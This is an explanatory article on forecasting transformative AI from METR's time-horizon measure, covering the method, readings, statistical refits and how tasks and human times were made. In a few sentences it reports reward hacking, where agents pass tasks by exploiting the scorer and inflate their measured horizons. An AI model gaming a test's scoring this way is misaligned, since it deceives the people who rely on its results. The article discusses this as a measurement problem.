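# Objections to forecasting transformative AI from the growth of time horizons

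## What a time horizon is and how it becomes a forecast

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line, so it can take many steps without help. An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a 50% time horizon of two hours. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, published the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, these horizons lie close to a straight line.

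Many forecasters extrapolate this trend. If the doubling continues, agents will soon complete software projects that take a person a month. From this, some forecasters predict transformative automation, meaning AI that does most economically valuable intellectual work, or enough AI research to speed up AI progress sharply. Some critics dispute the time horizons METR reports, others dispute that the trend will continue, and others dispute that a software test has much to do with a job. Understanding these objections requires knowing how METR measures time horizons.

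### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out METR's method. They began with a task suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks on which they could test every agent. No single existing test would do. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, nobody had built a benchmark with questions easy enough for a 2019 model and hard enough for a 2025 one, so METR combined three:

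- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.
- HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
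- RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, each meant to fill eight hours. In one of them the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing what it does.

A piece of code scores every task automatically.

METR next assigned each task a human completion time. It paid skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, it had no such timings and relied on estimates. For the RE-Bench tasks, baseliners instead had a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the score an agent must reach.

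Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. METR now uses six runs per task, according to its public tracker of time horizon measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

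For each agent separately, METR now fits an S-shaped curve, a logistic fit, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. One can write it as

logit p = a − b · log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes, p is the agent's chance of success, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant a is the agent's log-odds on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) is zero. The constant b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which a equals b · log₂(t), which works out as 2 to the power a/b.

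GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on two figures from METR's report on it: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points fix the curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and ln(4) is 1.386. Between 25 minutes and 137 minutes lie log₂(137) − log₂(25) = 7.10 − 4.64 = 2.45 doublings, over which the log-odds fall from 1.386 to zero. So b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.565, and a is 0.565 × 7.10, or about 4.01. The rest of the curve follows:

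| Human time of the task | log₂(t) | logit p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.91 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 4.64 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 5.91 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 7.10 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 8.91 | −1.02 | 26% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 13.29 | −3.50 | 3% |

The last row lies far beyond the longest task in the suite, so the data don't test it. The example also reverses the order of METR's procedure, which first finds the a and b that best fit the successes and failures on all the tasks, and then calculates the horizons from them. In that fit, each task counts for less if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

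The curve has only two constants, which limits the shapes it can take and affects comparisons between horizons at different success rates. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was first measured at a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double GPT-5's. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, hardly better than GPT-5's 25. The same arithmetic gives it a b of about 0.41, a flatter curve than GPT-5's. According to a January 2026 METR note, better performance on the hardest tasks can by itself lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the fit cannot change one end of the curve without changing the other.

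Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line through all the models gives one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

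### The readings so far

METR calls its first task suite TH1. In January 2026 it moved to TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. The first five rows below come from the TH1.1 release note (METR, 2026), which lists readings from both suites side by side.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon on TH1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
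| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | reading of May 2026 | none | roughly 16 hours |

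The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours, the point above which METR's tracker labels its measurements unreliable. The January readings also predate a correction. METR (2026) reports in a March note on its modelling assumptions that it had fixed a mistake in the fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. Individual readings therefore vary with the suite and the edition of the analysis. The horizon of o3, for example, has been reported as 94, 110 and 121 minutes.

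The doubling time has also changed, and it depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. Measured from 2019, it is 196 days on both TH1 and TH1.1, though METR carried over the old readings for models from before 2023 instead of re-testing them. Measured from 2023, it is 165 days on TH1 and 131 on TH1.1. Measured from 2024, it is 109 days on TH1 and 89 on TH1.1. The new suite steepened the recent trend because it lowered the readings of GPT-4 and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. All these values date from before the March correction.

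METR published a larger revision, TH2, on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the title goes on to call those capabilities harder to measure as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the revision adds tasks far longer than any in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. (Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time of the original chart. The 2025 paper's figure was seven.)

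Time horizons for the newest models are also estimated indirectly, from their scores on other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index internal to Anthropic to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Nobody ran those models on tasks of that length to get this figure.

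### What the number does not mean

According to the January 2026 note for METR, a five-hour horizon means that an agent can replace five hours of serial human labour at a 50% success rate. This is most often misread to mean that the agent can work unattended for five hours. The agent's own running time is usually several times shorter than the human's. The human time is used to measure how difficult the task is.

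Repeating a short task does not make it a long one. METR's tracker counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work among them. The measure is meant to capture long tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

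"Half the time" could mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each, and actual results fall in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Either way, a manager cannot hand over everything shorter than the horizon. According to the January note, some work, where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

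The human in the comparison is also someone new to the project. METR's tasks are low-context, meaning that a competent outsider can do them from the written instructions alone. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, who will be slower than somebody who knows the project.

The horizon covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. In an extreme example from the January note, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks but about two minutes at making coffee in the physical world. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers had taken the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away, when it provides little evidence about such AI. Kwa and colleagues note that their forecasts concern a one-month horizon on software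 tasks, not a general AI that could do a month of any kind of work, although they think past correlations between fields make the first some evidence for the second.

No measurement has settled what a very long horizon means. An agent with a three-year horizon might be a substitute for an employee who gets a manager's feedback along the way, or for one who does the whole job alone. The January note concludes that this question had no right answer, because no task in METR's suite at the time involved back-and-forth with a person.

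### The four claims in a forecast

Forecasts differ in how far they go beyond the chart. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a modest one in January 2026. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts, the best measured horizon was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. The forecast concerns METR's own measurement and nothing else, so it needs only that the measurement be meaningful and the growth go on. (Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.)

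Kwa and colleagues also forecast when AI would reach a longer horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029. They chose a month for two reasons. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI whom they cite, had argued in 2023 that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after roughly a month, so an agent with that horizon might learn the context of a workplace as a person does. Kwa and colleagues did not predict the effects of such a system, writing only that they "cannot rule out" that it would be transformative.

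Somebody who does predict it is committed to four claims:

1. The measure is sound. A time horizon captures something real about what an agent can do, and the readings are good enough to draw a line through.
2. The line continues. Horizons keep doubling at something like the present rate until they reach months or years.
3. Success on the suite carries over to real work.
4. Success on real work brings transformative automation.

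The forecast needs all of them.

Doubts about whether the measure is sound come from statistical re-analysis of METR's data and from inspection of the tasks and the human times. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the problems but calls the premise flawed because he objects to using human time to measure difficulty. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects among other things that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Evidence of reward hacking also casts doubt on the measure, since an agent that passes a task by exploiting the scorer gets an inflated time horizon. Evidence of training aimed at this kind of test casts doubt on it in part, but such training can also produce real skill on testable tasks, and then it is more of a problem for drawing conclusions about other tasks.

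Someone can accept every measurement and still doubt that the trend will continue, and both mathematical models of growth and expert forecasts bear on that question. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, expresses a mild form of this doubt. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. The post still treats the present rate as a sign that general AI may be only a few years away. Kwa and colleagues note that limits on computing could slow the trend, while training for agentic work and the automation of AI research could speed it up.

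The largest and most varied group of objections concerns the step from the suite to real work. Lee observes that workplace tasks are often hard to separate from other tasks and other people, that the goal may shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. METR calls such features "messiness". Evidence on how much messiness matters comes from human reviews of agents' output, measurements in fields other than software, and AI companies' records of their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks of a given length on their own, and Naam bases his case against the METR chart largely on those estimates.

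The dispute over the last step, from capable agents to transformative automation, is about economics and organisation as much as AI. According to the January note for METR, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human labour to fix. Estimating how much a given horizon would speed up research requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand. Forecasters who expect a long wait for transformative AI often base much of their argument on this step.

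### Level and slope

Cutting across the four claims is a distinction that decides how much an objection can do to a forecast. The trend is a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂(horizon) = level + (time elapsed / doubling time)

Critics can object to the line's level, arguing that agents can do less than it suggests by some constant factor, or to its slope, if they think the doubling time is longer than it looks or will soon lengthen.

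Suppose that every horizon is ten times too long, because real work is harder than test tasks or because METR's baseliners were slow. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it delays every future milestone, whether a one-month or a one-year horizon, by the same amount. The delay is about 23 months if horizons double every 207 days, and about 10 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2024. This is why Kwa and colleagues could write that, even with a tenfold error, agents would in under a decade be doing a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

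If the starting level stays the same but the doubling time rises from 207 days to 414, more distant milestones are delayed more, because every doubling takes longer. Starting from 12 hours, a one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings away, and the slower growth delays it by about 26 months. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) is 7.4 doublings away and is delayed by about 50 months.

Kwa and colleagues report more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon measurement, because the errors are correlated across agents. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI given their length, it overstated every agent's horizon, which raised the line without changing its slope. But an error confined to one end of the scale does change the slope. The January note credits an example of this to Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured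 human times, and only the newest agents succeed at them, so a systematic mistake in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

An objection can also concern both the level of the horizon and its growth rate. Naam maintains that at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from the METR trend are 33 times longer than the task lengths found in OpenAI's internal data. This is a claim about level, and he grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he also claims that the gap has been widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If he is right, a few more doublings of the METR trend would not close the gap.

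## Statistical re-analyses of the trend

METR publishes the outcomes of its agents' runs and the human time for every task, so anyone can fit a different curve to the same results. METR's own staff, two Berkeley statisticians and several forum writers have done so. Their changes moved the 50% horizons of recent agents by between a few percent and a factor of a little over two, but barely affected the doubling time. Most objections from this work therefore concern the level of the trend. The refits also revealed two problems with extending the trend far beyond the data. Several shapes of growth fit the data equally well, and equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty.

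### Which curve to fit

METR's note of March 2026 attributes the error corrected that month to regularization in the code that fitted a curve to each agent's results. The code applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve too flat. Flattening moves the point where a curve crosses 50% toward longer tasks for a strong agent, which passes most of the suite, and toward shorter tasks for a weak agent, which fails most of it. The penalty therefore overstated the time horizons of strong agents and understated those of weak ones, making the trend slightly too steep.

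The note also reports that when METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The cause is how the fit penalizes errors. It scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to each actual outcome. The penalty for failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success is ln(1000), or 6.9, compared with ln(2), or 0.7, for failing an even-chance task. Agents do sometimes fail trivial tasks, and a few such failures can make a flatter curve score best, because it gives those tasks a lower chance of success. A flatter curve drops below 80% sooner and below 50% later, so part of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon came from its mistakes on easy tasks. METR found a substantial effect of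 this kind only for Opus 4.6, the agent whose horizon was then closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that none reached 100%. Another used a curve with much thicker tails. A third used no formula and averaged the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

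To choose among them, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing family. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same slope for all agents, so that only their horizons differ. Figures elsewhere in the note imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. METR's published estimate for Opus 4.6, the best model it had measured, was more than 40% higher.

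In its January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that a spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces) constrained never to rise with task length would be better than the curve it used. It says it did not use one because the 80% horizon had begun as an afterthought and because it wanted the method to be easy for readers to understand.

### Too few tasks near the frontier

All these fits for Opus 4.6 fall well inside METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs from its data and refitting each time, so a wide interval means the estimate depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

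The intervals widen for the best agents because, as Lee explains, METR needs both tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't to estimate its time horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so there were few failures to show where its success rate falls. No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The range from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at an 89-day doubling time. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

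Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates for a while. According to METR's release note for TH1.1, its newer task suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But good tasks are expensive to make. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that a time horizon is easy to interpret but needs a lot of data, and that the team had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars.

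A handful of tasks can therefore greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and in the March note METR re-estimated every agent's horizon using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about twelve hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on three of these problems, on which Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since the model is good at optimisation problems generally.

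shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had made this complaint about the first suite. During 2025 the best agents' horizons moved through the range from one to four hours, and in that range TH1 had 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows what this did to a reading. It passed nearly 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, so one might expect a horizon somewhere above that. METR's estimate was 59 minutes, because the model had failed everything between two and four hours, and the fit had to accommodate those zeros. There were only six tasks in that bracket, by shash42's count, mostly contests in breaking into computer systems. The list of topics is public too, so a company could train for them, on purpose or not.

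shash42 went on to claim that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. As evidence, the post recovers METR's trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, with one assumed slope and no record of which tasks the model passed.

This objection is partly right, because on some task suites exponential growth in the horizon is equivalent to steady growth in accuracy. For example, a suite might have tasks spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of about 17 doublings. If each agent passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points of accuracy. A series of agents that gains 6 points every seven months therefore has a horizon that doubles every seven months.

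But the fitting doesn't make accuracy grow steadily. It doesn't use release dates, and as one commenter replied to shash42, whether a newly solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, added that the logistic curve isn't needed either, because even a deliberately crude straight line fitted to success against log task length gives exponential growth in horizons.

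The decision to use a logarithmic scale for human time does matter, and METR supports it with evidence that average success falls roughly in a straight line as tasks double in length. shash42 suspected that the line held only for tasks of under a minute. A commenter removed those tasks and found nearly the same slope, a drop of 7.6 percentage points per doubling compared with 7.2 for the full set. The fit was much looser, however, with human time explaining only about half the variation in success among the remaining tasks (R² of 0.51, down from 0.83).

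### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human completion time as exact in its fit. For tasks with several successful attempts, it could measure how much people's times varied. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the true time. Where it has no valid timing, METR uses researchers' estimates, and it estimates that 80% of these fall within a factor of four.

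With random errors of this size, a disproportionate number of the tasks listed as very long are there because somebody overestimated them, so an agent that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried capping every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also tried SIMEX, a method that adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates back to zero error. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the shared slope, SIMEX gave 7 hours 51 minutes, so two fits that had been hours apart now differed by only 13 minutes. On private tasks alone, the corrected figure was 5 hours 20 minutes.

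METR puts little weight on these values. When it added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizon.

Another error makes the horizons too short, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after five, the task counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, and found that this raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. But if METR's baseliners were all faster, or all slower, than the typical professional by as much as they typically differ from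 each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

In every variation that ErnestScribbler ran, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

Even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes humans, it would still be assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on all 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026).

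They started from the shared-slope curve that had done best in METR's own comparison, which is METR's usual formula, logit p = a − b · log₂(t), with the same b for every AI system. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible function f:

logit p = a − b · f(log₂(t))

The function f is a spline that can never fall as tasks get longer but can be steep in one stretch and flat in another. METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each AI system, without success. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline for all 26 systems, which bases each bend in the curve on far more data. Using a single spline also means f can be interpreted as converting human time into difficulty for AI in general.

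Model 2 comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to work out students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, from who answered what correctly. Each task gets its own difficulty θ:

logit p = a − b · θ

θ = f(log₂(t)) + an effect shared by the task's family + an effect of the task itself

Model 2 lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. It also accounts for repeated runs of one system on one task, which tend to have the same result. If the runs were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by the baseline curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight runs on eight different tasks.

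A flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a stiff one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on data held out from fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group using models fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each under three schemes for weighting tasks and families. Both models had better average scores than the baseline in all twelve combinations. Much of the gain came from six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the paper gives little reason to revise the latest horizon estimates.

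The weaker systems moved because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a longer task is hardly more difficult for AI than a shorter one. Outside it, difficulty rises roughly linearly with log time.

An AI system's 50% horizon is the task length t at which f(log₂(t)) equals a/b. Where f is flat, a small gain in a/b raises the horizon a lot. In a hypothetical case, difficulty (f) rises by a fifth of a unit per doubling of task length between 3 and 30 minutes, and by one unit per doubling elsewhere. A tenfold rise in horizon is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 requires a gain of less than 0.7 units in a/b, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires 3.3. The two rises look the same size on METR's chart. In the fitted results, the AI systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differ very little in their chances of success at tasks of any length.

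METR's line stays straight despite this, for a reason that Nguyen and Fithian call striking. When they stretched and shifted Model 2's ability scores (the values of a) to match the scale of METR's chart, the scores reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The scores were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's own horizons were.

METR's fit estimates each system's ability, a, from its results on every task, from one second to 30 hours. The flat stretch covers only part of that range, so a straight line is nearly right overall and the ability estimates are good. However, METR then converts ability into minutes as if the line were straight everywhere, so its chart shows ability on its suite well but has the wrong labels in minutes in the middle.

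The steady rise doesn't depend on the conversion into human time, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. But forecasting a one-month horizon requires that conversion in a range where there were no tasks to fit. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f should stay close to straight beyond the present tasks. If f flattens again somewhere between 30 hours and a month, agents will cross that range faster than a straight line implies, and if it steepens, they will take longer.

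Lewis (2026) raises a broader, philosophical version of this worry in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI has a unit like that. Lewis thinks benchmarks can only be used to rank models. A model that scores higher is probably better, but the gap in scores may correspond to a small improvement or a huge one. On something like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less. Lewis therefore thinks we can't use existing data to answer questions such as whether progress is accelerating.

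The flat stretch in METR's data illustrates Lewis's point, since a tenfold gain there represents less improvement than a tenfold gain elsewhere. The ability scores partly answer this objection, because one unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But those units are equal only in measuring performance on METR's suite, and Lewis's objection is about capability itself. The objection weakens some forecasts more than others. The claim that AI is improving faster than ever requires equal units, but the forecast that agents will complete month-long software tasks by 2029 does not, because anyone could check it by giving agents such tasks.

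### The shape of growth

Even if one asks only about horizons, the data don't settle whether growth is speeding up. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted an item-response model in which ability follows a chosen curve over calendar time, and tried four curves. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in horizons. A quadratic gives accelerating growth, a power law can bend either way, and the fourth levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well. The dates at which they reach a given 50% horizon differ a good deal:

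| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |

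The levelling curve almost never reaches either milestone. The other three shapes differ by ten months on the nearer milestone and by two and a half years on the further one. The 125-year figure is one group's threshold for a fully automated coder. Moss concludes that the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs about growth. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and still could not tell the four shapes apart, although a visible kink in the record, around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was hard to fit with any smooth curve.

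Moss's straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's figure for the same suite.

Moss's analysis of 80% horizons held up less well. Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, the model produced two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss took this to be an estimate of the first kind and too high by roughly a factor of ten. Kwa pointed out that METR's curve covers all tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so its figure should be closer to the second kind. Moss then withdrew the claim about what METR was computing. A statistician who does some work with METR later reported a similar model that, unlike Moss's, put the 80% horizons of recent systems above METR's figures, at twice their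 length. He suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies by including tasks whose human times were only estimates.

Re-analyses have changed the doubling time drastically only when they redefined the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human baseliners, where the two success curves cross. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Such fast growth is less surprising than it sounds, because when both curves are shallow, a small shift in either can move the crossing point to much longer tasks. METR gives little weight to the human success rates this definition relies on because it thinks the baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

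### How far the refits move a forecast

A percentage change in the horizon shifts a forecast date only by the time needed to make up the difference. The table converts the main results from METR and ErnestScribbler into months, assuming the doubling time stays the same.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in dates at an 89-day doubling time | Shift at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
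| Removing the slope penalty | down by up to 20% | up to 1 month later | up to 2 months later |
| Another reasonable curve | down by up to 35% | up to 2 months later | up to 4 months later |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | down 40% | 2 months later | 5 months later |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise (Opus 4.6) | down from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 months later | 8 months later |
| Counting failed human attempts | up 28 to 47% | 1 to 2 months earlier | 2 to 4 months earlier |
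| All baseliners too fast or too slow | up or down by a factor of 2.3 | 3 to 4 months either way | 8 months either way |

None of these re-analyses supports the view that month-long horizons are decades away, but they are a reason not to infer much from a single new data point.

The recent speed-up is also less secure than the long-run trend, because several of the corrections lower only the newest agents' time horizons. The rise from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours implies a doubling every 3.4 months. With Opus 4.6 at the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time becomes 5.5 months. Both doubling times are slightly too long because the GPT-5 estimate predates the March fix, and two points are weak evidence of a trend. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact, and the refits support his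 view. A doubling time somewhere between four and seven months is much harder to dispute.

All of these analyses, however, use the same tasks and the same timings. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that METR's tasks represent real ones and that human time means the same thing from task to task. Agreement between refits can't support either assumption. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that could change the doubling time but can't be detected in the published data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, the human times for the long tasks are too short for an ordinary professional, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, so there is little to check among the longest tasks.

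## How the tasks and the human times were made

The human times behind METR's chart come from three sets of attempts made under different conditions. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, in a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions (Kwa et al.). Outside professionals did the HCAST tasks, which supply nearly everything between one minute and 30 hours. They worked in the same environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The same pool of professionals did the RE-Bench problems, but they could use AI tools, so the scores agents have to match may be somewhat too high.

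Human times under about one minute therefore leave out most of the reading, while longer times include all of it. Agents' success rates also jump at that point. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute rating may reflect the length of the instructions as much as the difficulty of the work. The best agents passed through the 5-to-15-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so this affects the early part of the trend more than recent measurements.

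### Recruitment, pay and failed attempts

Witkin, citing the HCAST team's account, reports that METR recruited the professionals mainly through its employees' contacts. These recruits typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each. Kwa and colleagues used the attempts at the tasks they had selected. Somewhat more than half of those attempts succeeded, which left 286 usable times, an average of between three and four for each task that had any.

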